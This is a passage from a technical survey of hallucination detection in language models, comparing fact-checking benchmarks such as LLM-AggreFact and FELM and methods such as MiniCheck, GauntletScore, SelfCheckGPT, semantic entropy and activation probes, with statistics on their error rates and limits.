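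The correction is unreliable when most flags are false alarms and the false-alarm rate is uncertain. FacTool's specificity was measured on 177 true claims, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 90%. If the specificity is 90%, a flagged rate of 18% would mean that about 11% of claims were false. If it is 79%, the formula gives a negative error rate. The true rate behind the 5% estimate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 11%.

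PanCanBench has this problem at the top of its ranking, so it can identify a bad model but cannot measure how good the best ones are. Correcting for its published error rates reduces the 6.0% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.2%, since false alarms alone would produce 5.8%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the worst model, the correction only lowers the figure from 54% to 53%.

A weak checker makes the corrected estimate less certain. When *r* + *s* is close to 1, the checker is close to guessing, and the correction divides by a small number, which magnifies any uncertainty. For FacTool in the FELM retest, the denominator was only 0.16, so a change of one point in the flagged rate would move the corrected estimate by about six points.

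The formula also assumes, often wrongly, that the checker makes mistakes at the same rate on the new text as on the text used to test it. In Xie and colleagues' rerun with GPT-4o, FacTool flagged 19% of true claims instead of 15%. At that rate, the formula would again give a negative result if FacTool flagged 18% of all claims. Error rates can also differ between the models in a ranking. If one model writes more about obscure subjects, searches will confirm fewer of its true claims, and a single correction for all the models will make that model look less accurate than it is.

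The best remedy is to have people label a sample of claims from each model. Amatya and colleagues did this for 300 claims, 50 from each of their six models. Where both annotators agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. It accepted 35% of the original Llama model's biography claims, but if those accuracy rates held for that model, about 57% of the claims were supported. This is a rough estimate, because the rates combine all six models and two kinds of prompt.

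## LLM-AggreFact: checking claims against a supplied document

SAFE can misjudge a fact because its search failed or because it misjudged the results. A narrower kind of checker skips the search and only decides whether a supplied document supports a sentence. This suits summaries, where the original text is available, and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a chatbot looks up passages and writes its answer from them.

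Such a checker must not use its own knowledge of the world. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) spells out the usual convention that a true claim counts as unsupported if the document does not establish it. Claims that the document contradicts get the same label as claims that it leaves open.

### One checker, eleven datasets

LLM-AggreFact is the main public benchmark for this task. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) introduced it as a collection of ten existing datasets in which people had labeled whether a document supported each claim. The maintainers later added an eleventh, RAGTruth (LLM-AggreFact, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*). The test set now has 29,320 claims. A checker's headline score is the unweighted average of its balanced accuracy on the eleven datasets, so WiCE, with 358 claims, counts as much as RAGTruth, with 16,371.

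Many checkers produce a score and need a cut-off to turn it into a verdict. Tang and colleagues use one fixed cut-off for all the datasets, which greatly affects some checkers' results. SummaC-CV, an older checker, scored 62.1% with the fixed cut-off but 71.3% with one tuned to each dataset. Someone with a new kind of text usually has no labeled examples for tuning, so the lower figure is more realistic. The fixed cut-off makes the benchmark a test of generality, but a limited one, because every dataset involves the same task on English text and none requires a checker to run code.

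### How MiniCheck learned from invented documents

Tang and colleagues trained a small model, MiniCheck, for this task. They wanted it to detect errors like one in a summary of an interview about airlines. In the interview, Lin says that some airlines will blame factors beyond their control, such as weather and labor problems. Trippler replies, "Weather, I understand. Labor: Come on, airlines, let's get it together." According to the summary, airlines argue that weather and labor problems are beyond their control, "but experts disagree". That is wrong about the weather, which Trippler accepts as an excuse. To detect the error, a checker has to consider the two factors separately and combine the two speakers' remarks.

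Labeled examples of such errors were scarce, so Tang and colleagues created their own. In one method, they started with a human-written claim and generated documents to go with it.

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into facts. Suppose one fact is that a bridge opened in 1931.
2. GPT-4 writes two sentences that establish the fact only in combination, such as "The bridge opened two years after the station" and "The station opened in 1929".
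3. GPT-4 writes a passage that includes the sentence pairs for all the facts. This passage supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another passage but leaves out one sentence, such as the one with the station's date. This passage no longer supports the claim.
5. The passages are then paired with shorter claims built from some of the facts. The passage without the station's date still supports a shorter claim that doesn't mention when the bridge opened.

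The same claim therefore appears with both labels, and a model cannot learn to judge claims by how plausible they sound.

The other method starts with a real document, so that the training text is more like the text the checker will be used on. GPT-4 summarizes each third of the document in one sentence. The procedure then deletes one sentence at a time from that third, and GPT-4 decides which facts in the summary the remaining text still supports.

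Tang and colleagues trained Flan-T5, a Google model with 770 million parameters, on 14,000 of these examples and 21,000 difficult ones from an older dataset. The resulting MiniCheck model averaged 74.7% on the original ten datasets, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking all 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

A small model could compete because the document supplies the facts, so the checker needs careful reading more than broad knowledge. The invented examples trained that skill, and without them the same model scored 59.9%. Much of their benefit, however, came from a better-placed cut-off. When Tang and colleagues tuned the cut-off for each dataset, the benefit shrank from 14.8 points to 6.0.

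Splitting a sentence into facts before judging it raised GPT-4's average score by 0.3 points and lowered MiniCheck's by 1.4, at two to four times the cost. Splitting did little to improve the judgments here, though it still helps a checker search for evidence and show where an error lies.

MiniCheck no longer matched large models when claims required harder reasoning. *Verifying the Verifiers* compares a later, larger version of MiniCheck with OpenAI's o1, which was given nine worked examples in its prompt. On CoverBench, a collection of claims about tables and other complex material, MiniCheck's F1, averaged over the two classes, was 59.3%, and o1's was 75.1%.

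### GauntletScore: three readers and a fixed rule

*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a commercial checker that combines the judgments of several models. In November 2026 it averaged 79.51% on the full test set. The best published average was 79.45%, from a single model called nimble-v4-max. GauntletScore's 95% interval runs from 78.5% to 80.5%, so the 0.06-point difference is within the margin of error.

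GauntletScore first classifies the claim and identifies which parts need checking. Readers A and B, two inexpensive models that return a label and a probability instead of text, then answer fixed-choice questions about each part. GauntletScore also runs Reader C, a larger general-purpose model, unless A and B both find the claim supported with high confidence. It used Reader C for about four claims in five.

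A fixed Bayesian rule combines the answers. It starts with even odds that the claim is supported and updates them after each answer:

new odds = old odds × P(answer if supported) / P(answer if unsupported)

If a "yes" is four times as likely for a supported claim as for an unsupported one, one "yes" moves the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. A second, independent "yes" moves them to 16:1, or 94%. Models that read the same document often make the same mistakes, so treating their answers as independent would lead to overconfidence. GauntletScore limits the effect of each answer and counts evidence with a shared origin only once. It accepts a contradiction only when two readers agree on it. Hobbs and Hinson chose the rules and thresholds on separate development data and keep the values secret.

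The combination scored 1.7 points higher than Reader A alone and 2.2 points higher than Reader B alone. Its advantage over Reader C is less clear. On a sample of 2,992 claims, GauntletScore reached 80.0% and Reader C alone reached 79.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore. Outsiders cannot rerun the system, but anyone can recompute its score from the published verdicts.

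The average conceals large differences between datasets:

| Dataset | Source of the claims | Test claims | Share unsupported | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVEAL | Steps in models' reasoning | 1,710 | 77% | 85% | 96% | 91% |
| LFQA | Long answers | 1,911 | 41% | 89% | 90% | 89% |
| RAGTruth | Text written from supplied material | 16,371 | 8% | 91% | 85% | 88% |
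| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences | 358 | 69% | 93% | 71% | 82% |
| FactCheck-GPT | ChatGPT answers | 1,566 | 76% | 89% | 73% | 81% |
| TofuEval-MeetB | Meeting summaries | 772 | 19% | 73% | 88% | 80% |
| ClaimVerify | Search engines' answers | 1,088 | 27% | 69% | 86% | 78% |
| AggreFact-CNN | News summaries | 558 | 10% | 58% | 95% | 76% |
| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence news summaries | 558 | 49% | 85% | 65% | 75% |
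| TofuEval-MediaS | Interview summaries | 726 | 24% | 58% | 91% | 75% |
| ExpertQA | Answers to experts' questions | 3,702 | 20% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A detector can score high and still raise many false alarms. On RAGTruth, GauntletScore caught about 1,150 unsupported claims but also flagged about 2,280 supported ones, so only about a third of its flags were correct.

### Why the best scores stay near 80%

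GPT-4 averaged 75.3% on the ten original datasets in 2024, and GauntletScore averaged 78.7% in late 2026. Their scores on ExpertQA were almost the same, at 59.2% and 60.0%. Language models improved greatly over those years, so weak models probably don't fully explain the remaining errors.

Do Rosario and Atef tested GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models of 2026, on 495 claims from the development set. It scored 73.8%, and a higher reasoning setting added only 0.3 points. Jev, a far cheaper model, scored 73.3%. Both models were wrong on the same 66 claims, about three times as many as would be expected if their errors were independent. This overlap could mean that the claims are hard or that the labels are wrong.

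*Verifying the Verifiers* attempts to separate these causes. Four models judged 1,749 claims from 14 datasets, including all eleven in LLM-AggreFact. People then examined the 344 cases where a model disagreed with the human label and its reasoning satisfied three AI judges. They judged 117 of these cases to be mislabeled, 159 to be ambiguous, and 68 to be clear mistakes by the models.

Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous claims raised o1's average F1 from 72.7% to 85.4%. MiniCheck's rose less, from 73.4% to 81.2%, and it fell from second place to fifth among the nine models. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers looked for bad labels only among claims where a model had disagreed with the label. The proportions of wrong labels and ambiguous claims may also differ in the full datasets, since the researchers had filtered and rebalanced the claims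 beforehand.

AggreFact-CNN changed the most. The number of its claims labeled unsupported fell from 47 to 21 after the review. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023) had already estimated that at least 6% of the labels in AggreFact were wrong.

Wrong labels distort a checker's score most when they fall in the smaller class. AggreFact-CNN's test set has 57 unsupported claims and 501 supported ones. If 20 of the 57 unsupported labels were wrong, a perfect checker would appear to miss 20 errors and score about 82%. It would score 98% if the 20 wrong labels were among the 501 supported ones instead.

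Labels also miss errors, because people overlook them. For *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), annotators reviewed errors that a model had suggested in a set of summaries, which raised the number of known errors from 1,627 to 2,131. According to OpenTrain's summary of the paper on RT4CHART, a newer checker, re-annotating RAGTruth revealed 1.68 times as many hallucinations as the original labels. Some of the apparent false alarms on RAGTruth may therefore be real errors.

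Researchers define "supported" differently, so more careful annotation would not settle every case. Under the prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026), the source must directly support or trivially entail every factual claim, and the model must reject a sentence when in doubt. Under the prompt in *FaithLens* (2025), a statement counts as supported if the document strongly implies it. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) uses separate labels for explicit and implicit support instead of a single threshold.

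The difference matters for ordinary sentences. In one AggreFact-CNN example, a summary refers to the "Red Devils" where the article has "United". A reader who knows that both names mean Manchester United would accept the summary, but another reader might not. If such inferences are labeled as supported in one dataset but not in another, no fixed checker can match the labels in both.

Checkers also differ in how readily they pass doubtful claims. Jev and GPT-6 Astra had almost the same balanced accuracy, but Jev passed 23% of the unsupported claims and Astra 14%. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) found a sharper contrast on ExpertQA. GPT-4 Turbo passed 68% of supported claims and caught 53% of unsupported ones, while these rates were nearly reversed for a later version of MiniCheck.

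GauntletScore's strictness lowered its score on WiCE, where it passed 71% of supported claims and Reader A passed 88%. Hobbs and Hinson had AI agents review 30 of GauntletScore's errors on WiCE. The agents attributed most of the checker's own mistakes to rejecting fair paraphrases or insisting on trivial details, but no person checked their review.

Some of the remaining errors reflect the difficulty of the task. AggreFact-CNN treats a whole summary, averaging 3.2 sentences, as one claim, so a single wrong detail makes all of it unsupported. GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, and Reader A caught 21. GauntletScore was right and Reader A wrong on 15 summaries, and in eight of these the difference came from reading the summary one sentence at a time. Splitting the summaries had also raised GPT-4's score on this dataset from 66.7% to 70.1%, although it made almost no difference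 to GPT-4's overall average.

Checkers also rely too much on matching words. Godbole and Jia found that when a summary or long answer copied most of its wording from the source, checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims. Checkers were also more likely to reject supported claims that were heavily paraphrased. This reliance on wording makes a changed name in a copied sentence easy to miss, and better labels would not fix the problem.

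### Supported but false

On November 3, 1948, the *Chicago Daily Tribune* printed the headline "Dewey Defeats Truman". Harry Truman had won, but the newspaper had gone to press before the result was clear. Suppose a chatbot receives that front page and writes, "Thomas Dewey won the 1948 US presidential election." A checker that compares the sentence with the page should pass it, and LLM-AggreFact would count that verdict as correct, even though the sentence is false.

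If the chatbot had written that Truman won, the checker should have flagged this true sentence, because the page contradicts it. Neither verdict comes from misreading the page, so a stronger model would not help. Adding more models to check the same page would not help either, since they would presumably all agree. The checker needs another source to catch the error. GauntletScore can search the web in normal use, but Hobbs and Hinson switched this off for the benchmark.

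True claims that the document omits are much more common than misprinted headlines. FactCheck-GPT, one of the eleven datasets, comes from *Factcheck-Bench*, where only a quarter of the settled claims were false. In LLM-AggreFact, 76% of the FactCheck-GPT items are unsupported, apparently because the same claim is paired with several retrieved passages, most of them irrelevant. A checker can correctly label a true claim "unsupported" by such a passage, but a reader who takes that label to mean "false" will be misled.

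The source can also be accurate but wrong for the question. If an employee asks how much leave the company offers, a RAG system might retrieve last year's handbook and correctly report a number that no longer applies. The checker compares the answer only with that handbook, so it should label the answer supported. The check also doesn't establish whether a work cited in an answer exists, which requires a separate lookup.

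Supplying several documents does not necessarily solve this. Tang and colleagues count a sentence as supported if any one document supports it, even if another contradicts it. Given both articles from the earlier peach example, a checker that follows this rule would accept either state as the leading producer.

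## SelfCheckGPT and other checks that use no outside evidence

Sometimes there is no trustworthy document to check against, and a search finds nothing useful. The simplest fallback is to ask the model to check its own output, but in FacTool's tests ChatGPT missed most of its own false claims this way. Other methods instead measure how much the model's answers vary when it repeats a task, or examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text.

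### Comparing repeated answers

When a model has learned a fact well, it usually gives the same answer every time, whereas details it makes up tend to change. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses this difference to check for errors. It gives the model the original prompt several more times, with some randomness in how the model picks its words, and compares each sentence of the first answer with each new answer.

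In one version, a small classifier makes the comparison. For a sentence *r* and a new answer *Sₙ*, it produces one number for contradiction, *c*, and one for support, *e*. SelfCheckGPT turns these into a probability and averages it over the *N* new answers:

P(contradiction | *r*, *Sₙ*) = exp(*c*) / (exp(*c*) + exp(*e*))

score(*r*) = (1/*N*) × the sum of P(contradiction | *r*, *Sₙ*) over all *N* answers

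Suppose a model writes a short biography of an invented chemist, and SelfCheckGPT draws five more biographies. The probabilities might look like this:

| Sentence | In fact | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was a chemist. | True | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| She was born in 1931. | False | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| She studied at Oxford. | False | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

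Four of the five new biographies give a different birth year, so the sentence with the birth year gets a high score. All five repeat the mistake about Oxford, so SelfCheckGPT gives the sentence with that mistake almost the same score as the true sentence.

The classifier can also label two texts as having no bearing on each other, but the formula leaves this option out, so a biography that never mentions the birth year still raises or lowers the score. Another version of SelfCheckGPT asks ChatGPT whether each new answer supports the sentence, and counts a yes as 0, a no as 1 and an unclear reply as 0.5. An answer that leaves out a detail in the sentence therefore tends to count against the sentence.

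For the main test, GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, wrote 238 biographies, and annotators labeled their 1,908 sentences for accuracy. SelfCheckGPT drew 20 new answers for each biography. Its average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged sentences that contained an error, averaged over all cut-offs, was 93% with ChatGPT as the judge and nearly as high with the classifier. But 73% of the sentences contained an error, so flagging at random would have scored 73%. The ChatGPT version scored 67% at picking out the accurate sentences, compared with 27% for guessing.

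SelfCheckGPT needs the original prompt and access to the model that answered it. An editor who receives only a finished article cannot use it.

### Semantic entropy

Answers can differ in wording but have the same meaning. A simple measure of variation would treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers to a question about the capital of France. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) avoid this by grouping answers by meaning before measuring variation. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other.

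The method then computes the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. If a share *pₖ* of the answers falls into group *k*, then

H = −Σ *pₖ* ln *pₖ*

Farquhar and colleagues give the example of sotorasib, a cancer drug that targets a mutant protein called KRAS G12C. A model sometimes answers correctly and sometimes names a different mutant, G12D. Suppose that seven of ten answers say G12C and three say G12D. Then

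H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 0.61

H is 0 when all ten answers mean the same thing, even if their wording differs, and reaches its maximum of ln 10 (about 2.30) when all ten mean different things.

This score applies to the question rather than to a particular answer, so a user who received the correct answer about sotorasib would see the same 0.61 as one who received the wrong answer. SelfCheckGPT can distinguish the two answers because about seven of the ten samples would contradict "G12D" and only three would contradict "G12C".

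Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions with six open models. Its average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed from the exact wording. A classifier trained on the models' activations also scored 0.69, even though it was trained with labeled examples, which semantic entropy does not use.

Long answers need extra steps, because two biographies of the same person may differ simply because they cover different subjects. The method therefore splits a biography into claims and, for each claim, has a language model write questions that the claim would answer. The original model answers each question three times, and the method computes the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, the method worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

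The grouping can be too strict. A model that was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes replied "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in separate groups and treated a correct answer as a probable error.

### Errors that a model repeats

SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy both measure how stable an answer is, not whether it is true. If a model gives a particular answer 95% of the time, about 5% of new samples will disagree with it, whether it is right or wrong. Drawing 100 samples instead of five estimates that 5% more accurately but gives no more information about whether the answer is true.

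Farquhar and colleagues state this limit explicitly. They aim to detect only "confabulations", meaning wrong answers that change for arbitrary reasons, and they exclude misconceptions that the model learned from its training data. Their AUROC counts errors of every kind, so missing the stable ones already lowers it.

It is harder to find out how common stable errors are. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) give some counts for Llama-3.1-8B in *When the Wrong Key Wins*. For questions the model had answered wrongly, they tested separately whether it had the knowledge it needed. With a math problem, for example, they gave it the calculations without the story. They also had the model answer each original question six more times.

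The table shows the errors by category and the AUROC of the two sampling methods. In ScientistQA, the model chooses which of two scientists fits a description. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, GSM8K school math problems, and DROP questions about a supplied passage. A few errors did not fit any category.

| | ScientistQA | TriviaQA | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers examined | 1,334 | 500 | 471 | 500 |
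| Had the knowledge, wrong 5 or 6 times out of 6 | 35% | 11% | 47% | 57% |
| Had the knowledge, wrong 2 to 4 times out of 6 | 15% | 2% | 20% | 10% |
| Lacked the knowledge or had it wrong | 48% | 85% | 28% | 33% |
| SelfCheckGPT, AUROC | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Semantic entropy, AUROC | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Even when the model seemed to have the necessary knowledge, most of its errors were persistent. Resampling exposes an error only if the answers differ, but a model that is wrong six times can give six different answers. This probably explains why SelfCheckGPT did well on GSM8K, where a faulty solution can end in almost any number. ScientistQA offers only two names, so a persistent error nearly always repeats the same wrong name, and both sampling methods performed close to chance.

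These figures may understate the problem, because Tong and colleagues do not report how often the model repeated its errors when it lacked the knowledge. In TriviaQA, 48% of the errors were on questions where the model strongly favored a wrong answer over the right one when tested without the accompanying text. Many of those errors would presumably recur in new samples too.

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six detection methods on four small models and found that semantic entropy was, on the whole, slightly higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, the reverse of what the method assumes. Cherif attributes this to small models converging on common misconceptions when they are wrong but phrasing correct answers in varied ways.

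The detailed results do not fit this explanation well. Semantic entropy did slightly better than chance on TruthfulQA, the one of the three test sets made up of questions that invite misconceptions, with an AUROC of about 0.55. The reversal was strongest on multiple-choice science questions, where the AUROC was 0.30, but the models gave only five wrong answers there. Cherif reversed the scores before comparing the methods. A user could do the same only after checking enough answers by hand to know that the scores were backward.

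### Asking a second model

When a model repeats an error across samples, a different model may not make the same error. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) asks the original model several rewordings of a question, puts the question to another model, and looks for disagreement among the answers. The paper reports better detection than from resampling one model with one prompt.

A second model helps most when it has more factual knowledge than the first. In FacTool's tests, GPT-4 without tools caught nearly twice as many of ChatGPT's false claims as ChatGPT did. Manakul and colleagues had less success using Meta's LLaMA to estimate how improbable GPT-3's sentences were, expecting false sentences to be less probable. The best LLaMA-based score had an average precision of about 81%, compared with about 88% for the best score based on GPT-3's own probabilities.

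Models trained on similar text also share mistakes, as Jev and GPT-6 Astra did on LLM-AggreFact. When a second model repeats the mistake, the false claim looks better supported. If the models disagree, the checker still has to work out which one is right.

An experiment by Tong and colleagues shows that changing the question can expose some errors that resampling misses. In one example, a model has to decide whether a musician is Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart. According to the prompt, the musician recorded for Warner Bros. Records, which is true of both men, and was not associated with the All-Stars, which rules out Clapton. The model still chooses Clapton, perhaps because it associates the label more strongly with him than with Stewart.

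Tong and colleagues selected 91 wrongly answered ScientistQA questions in which one phrase pulled the model toward the wrong name and another toward the right one. Masking the misleading phrase raised the share of correct answers from 38% to 52%, while masking a random phrase of the same length left it at 38%. Masking the helpful phrase lowered it to 15%. The experimenters could tell which phrase was which because they knew the correct answers, but a checker has to infer this from how the model's preferences shift.

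### Reading the model's activations

Another approach is to look for signs of error inside the model. Researchers record its activations while it answers questions, label the answers as right or wrong, and train a small classifier to predict the labels from the activations. The classifier, often called a probe, takes little compute to run because it needs no new samples. However, it needs access to the activations, and it may learn patterns specific to its training questions.

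Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested this on "hallucination neurons". Earlier research had found that these units, fewer than 0.1% of those in certain layers of a model, were enough to predict its errors on trivia questions. Vaddi and Vaddi trained similar classifiers for five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on six kinds of task: trivia, law, finance, science, moral judgment and finding security flaws in code. They then tested every classifier on all six.

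The classifiers averaged an AUROC of 0.78 on the task they were trained on and 0.56 on other tasks, and the drop appeared in all five models. In the worst case Vaddi and Vaddi highlight, a classifier trained on code scored 0.21 on moral judgment, which means that it rated a correct answer as more suspicious than a wrong one 79% of the time. The best transfer was between law and science, at about 0.7 in both directions. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that the two subjects involve similar reasoning, but both tests are also multiple-choice.

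Some of these classifiers may have been detecting which answer the model gave rather than whether it was false. If a model's "yes" answers are wrong more often than its "no" answers, a classifier could score well just by telling the two apart, and the pattern could be reversed on a task where "no" is wrong more often. Vaddi and Vaddi do not rule this out. They did find that switching off the selected neurons changed the error rate by only about 0.2 percentage points, so the neurons were at most a sign of errors, not an important cause.

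Moving a probe to a different model is harder still. In a pilot experiment for *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026), classifiers trained on the raw activations of one model scored between 0.47 and 0.52 on another, which is no better than guessing. Each model develops its own way of encoding information during training, so the thousandth number in a layer of Llama has no particular relation to the thousandth number in a layer of Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba.

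In their main comparison, Deng and colleagues trained four existing detectors on models from two families and tested them on a third, with similar results. On the Llama and Qwen models, the detectors' average scores were between 0.49 and 0.52, while semantic entropy, which needs no training, scored between 0.69 and 0.72.

CHORD itself did much better, with an average AUROC between 0.79 and 0.83 on the same Llama and Qwen models. It uses differences in activations across the words of an answer, the model's layers and blocks of numbers within a layer, rather than what each number means in a particular model. During training, it repeatedly sets one model aside and favors changes that improve detection on that model. The results show that activations contain some information about errors that carries over between models, although ordinary probes fail to use it. CHORD was trained and tested on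 the same kinds of questions, so the tests do not show whether it also works on new subjects.

### A detector that carries over in part

Tong and colleagues built a detector from the idea behind the Clapton example. It works in three steps.

1. It masks the words of the question two at a time and measures how far each change shifts the model's preference between its own answer and an alternative.
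2. It deletes the pair of words with the most influence and repeats the measurements on what remains.
3. A trained classifier combines these measurements with some of the model's activations and estimates whether the answer is correct.

Deleting a misleading phrase that caused an error should move the model toward the right answer, while deleting the phrase that supported a correct answer should mostly leave the model undecided.

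Tong and colleagues trained this detector on TriviaQA and then applied it to DROP without adjustment. They trained a separate detector for each of three models, so the experiment tests transfer to new questions but not to new models.

| Model | Trained and tested on TriviaQA | Trained on TriviaQA, tested on DROP | Trained and tested on DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Mistral | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
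| Qwen | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

The transferred detectors are clearly better than guessing, unlike most of the hallucination-neuron classifiers. They still perform much worse after transfer, and for Llama they do worse than methods that need no training. On the same DROP answers, SelfCheckGPT scored 0.77 and semantic entropy 0.75.

The high TriviaQA scores also depend on help that a real checker would not have. For each question, the detector compared two candidate answers, one of which was always correct. DROP was a fairer test, because a language model wrote the alternative without using the correct answer. When Tong and colleagues removed the alternative and trained new detectors, Llama's score on DROP fell from 0.92 to 0.87 and Qwen's from 0.91 to 0.73. They did not report a transfer test without the alternative.

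The detector transferred better when the format stayed the same. After training on questions about scientists, it scored between 0.85 and 0.93 on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. Like the training questions, these asked the model to choose between two candidates, and Tong and colleagues kept only those where the model knew the relevant facts about both. Vaddi and Vaddi's tasks had much less in common, which may explain why their classifiers transferred so badly.

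Scores on familiar questions can also be misleading if the training and test data cover the same people. ScientistQA has several questions about each person. When Tong and colleagues let questions about the same person appear in both sets, the AUROC of one ordinary probe rose from 0.77 to 0.90. The probe had apparently learned something about particular people, which would not help with anyone new.

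In the same experiments, a detector with access to outside evidence did much better. Tong and colleagues gave MiniCheck full profiles of the scientists and had it compare how well the profiles supported each candidate. It reached an AUROC of 0.99 on ScientistQA, compared with 0.79 for the perturbation detector and 0.58 for SelfCheckGPT. Tong and colleagues therefore recommend their own method only when no reliable source is available.

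### Cut-offs that do not carry over

Even if a detector ranks answers well, a cut-off that suits one set of questions may fail on another. HalluScan gave four models 50 questions from each of three sources, for a total of 200 answers per source. The models' answers were wrong 93% of the time on TruthfulQA, 74% on Natural Questions (real Google queries) and 2.5% on ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice school science).

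Cherif chose the cut-off with the best F1 on one source and applied it to all three. The table gives the average F1 for wrong answers across the six detection methods. The last row, calculated from the base rates, gives the score for a checker that flags every answer.

| Cut-off chosen on | Tested on TruthfulQA | Tested on Natural Questions | Tested on ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.06 |
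| Natural Questions | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| None (flag every answer) | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

A cut-off chosen on TruthfulQA was almost useless on ARC-Challenge, where its F1 was 0.06. A detector would get that score if it caught all five wrong answers but also flagged about 157 of the 195 correct ones. The cut-off chosen on ARC-Challenge had the opposite problem and missed many errors on the other two sources.

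The scores of 0.82 and 0.85 mostly reflect how often the models were wrong, and flagging every answer would have scored higher.

Base rates also distort HalluScan's overall ranking, which pools all 600 answers. The best method, in which a model rates its confidence in its own claims, had a pooled AUROC of 0.69. A detector that scored answers only by the source of the question, with high scores for TruthfulQA and low scores for ARC-Challenge, would have reached about 0.91 without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones within any of the three sources.

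The evidence from ARC-Challenge is thin, because it rests on five wrong answers from models with at most 3 billion parameters. The sources also differ in format and subject, so the base rate may not be the only reason the cut-offs failed. But rare errors also make it harder to set a new cut-off. If a developer wanted to use 50 wrong answers to set one, and the model was wrong 2.5% of the time, they would have to label about 2,000 answers.

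## FELM and the detection of errors in reasoning, mathematics and code

A cut-off or probe tuned on one kind of question often fails on another, so researchers need to test a general-purpose checker on several kinds. In *FELM*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) collected 847 ChatGPT answers for this purpose, covering world knowledge, science and technology, writing and recommendations, mathematics, and reasoning. The OpenFactCheck comparison used only the world-knowledge answers, and FacTool did little better than guessing on them.

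### Errors in five kinds of text

Chen and colleagues divided the answers into 4,425 segments, usually one sentence each, and expert annotators marked 785 of them (18%) as wrong. The researchers preferred segments to extracted claims because a program can highlight a segment in the original answer.

The annotators sorted the errors into four types. Knowledge errors are false statements, and reasoning errors are faulty steps. In a "fooled" error, the model accepts a false premise in the question, as when ChatGPT agreed that New Year's Day 2023 fell on Friday the 13th. The fourth type is irrelevant content, which counts as an error even if it is true.

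Chen and colleagues used three models as checkers and gave them different kinds of help. The table shows the share of wrong segments that GPT-4 caught.

| Domain | Base rate | No help | Told to reason first | Given web addresses | Given passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 28% | 27% | 37% | 36% | 40% |
| Science and technology | 15% | 12% | 16% | 18% | 25% |
| Writing and recommendations | 17% | 13% | 15% | 31% | 44% |
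| Mathematics | 20% | 30% | 32% | – | – |
| Reasoning | 14% | 47% | 60% | – | – |

Passages helped most with writing and recommendations, although the share of flags that were correct fell there from 90% to 64%. Telling GPT-4 to reason before giving a verdict helped most with reasoning problems, where the share of correct flags also rose, from 59% to 68%, but it made almost no difference in mathematics.

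The passages came from web pages that the annotators had already found, so GPT-4 did not have to search. It still missed more than half of the errors in each domain where it was given passages. Using the best kind of help for each domain would have raised its overall error recall to only about 42%.

Of the other two checkers, ChatGPT, which was judging its own answers, caught only 3% of the wrong segments without help and 10% with passages. Vicuna-33B caught 73% without help, but only 18% of the segments it flagged were wrong, the rate expected from random flagging.

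Chen and colleagues also tried splitting segments into short claims. With passages, this raised ChatGPT's F1 score for detecting errors from 16% to 26% but lowered GPT-4's from 48% to 46%. They did not try it on mathematics or reasoning, because the steps in a solution depend on one another and make little sense alone.

### Strong models that missed most errors

In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) used the same prompts for every task, with no search or other tools. Their collection, ReaLMistake, contains 900 answers that GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B wrote for three tasks. The models had to write and solve a math problem that met a list of requirements, explain whether some evidence supported each part of a claim, and either answer a question or recognize that the question contained a factual mistake.

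The next table covers the answers written by GPT-4. The checker in the third column is a later version of GPT-4.

| Task | Answers with errors | Caught by GPT-4 | Caught by Claude 3 Opus | Caught by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a math problem | 62% | 60% | 36% | 82% |
| Check a claim against evidence | 63% | 12% | 39% | 95% |
| Spot a faulty question | 62% | 13% | 26% | 86% |

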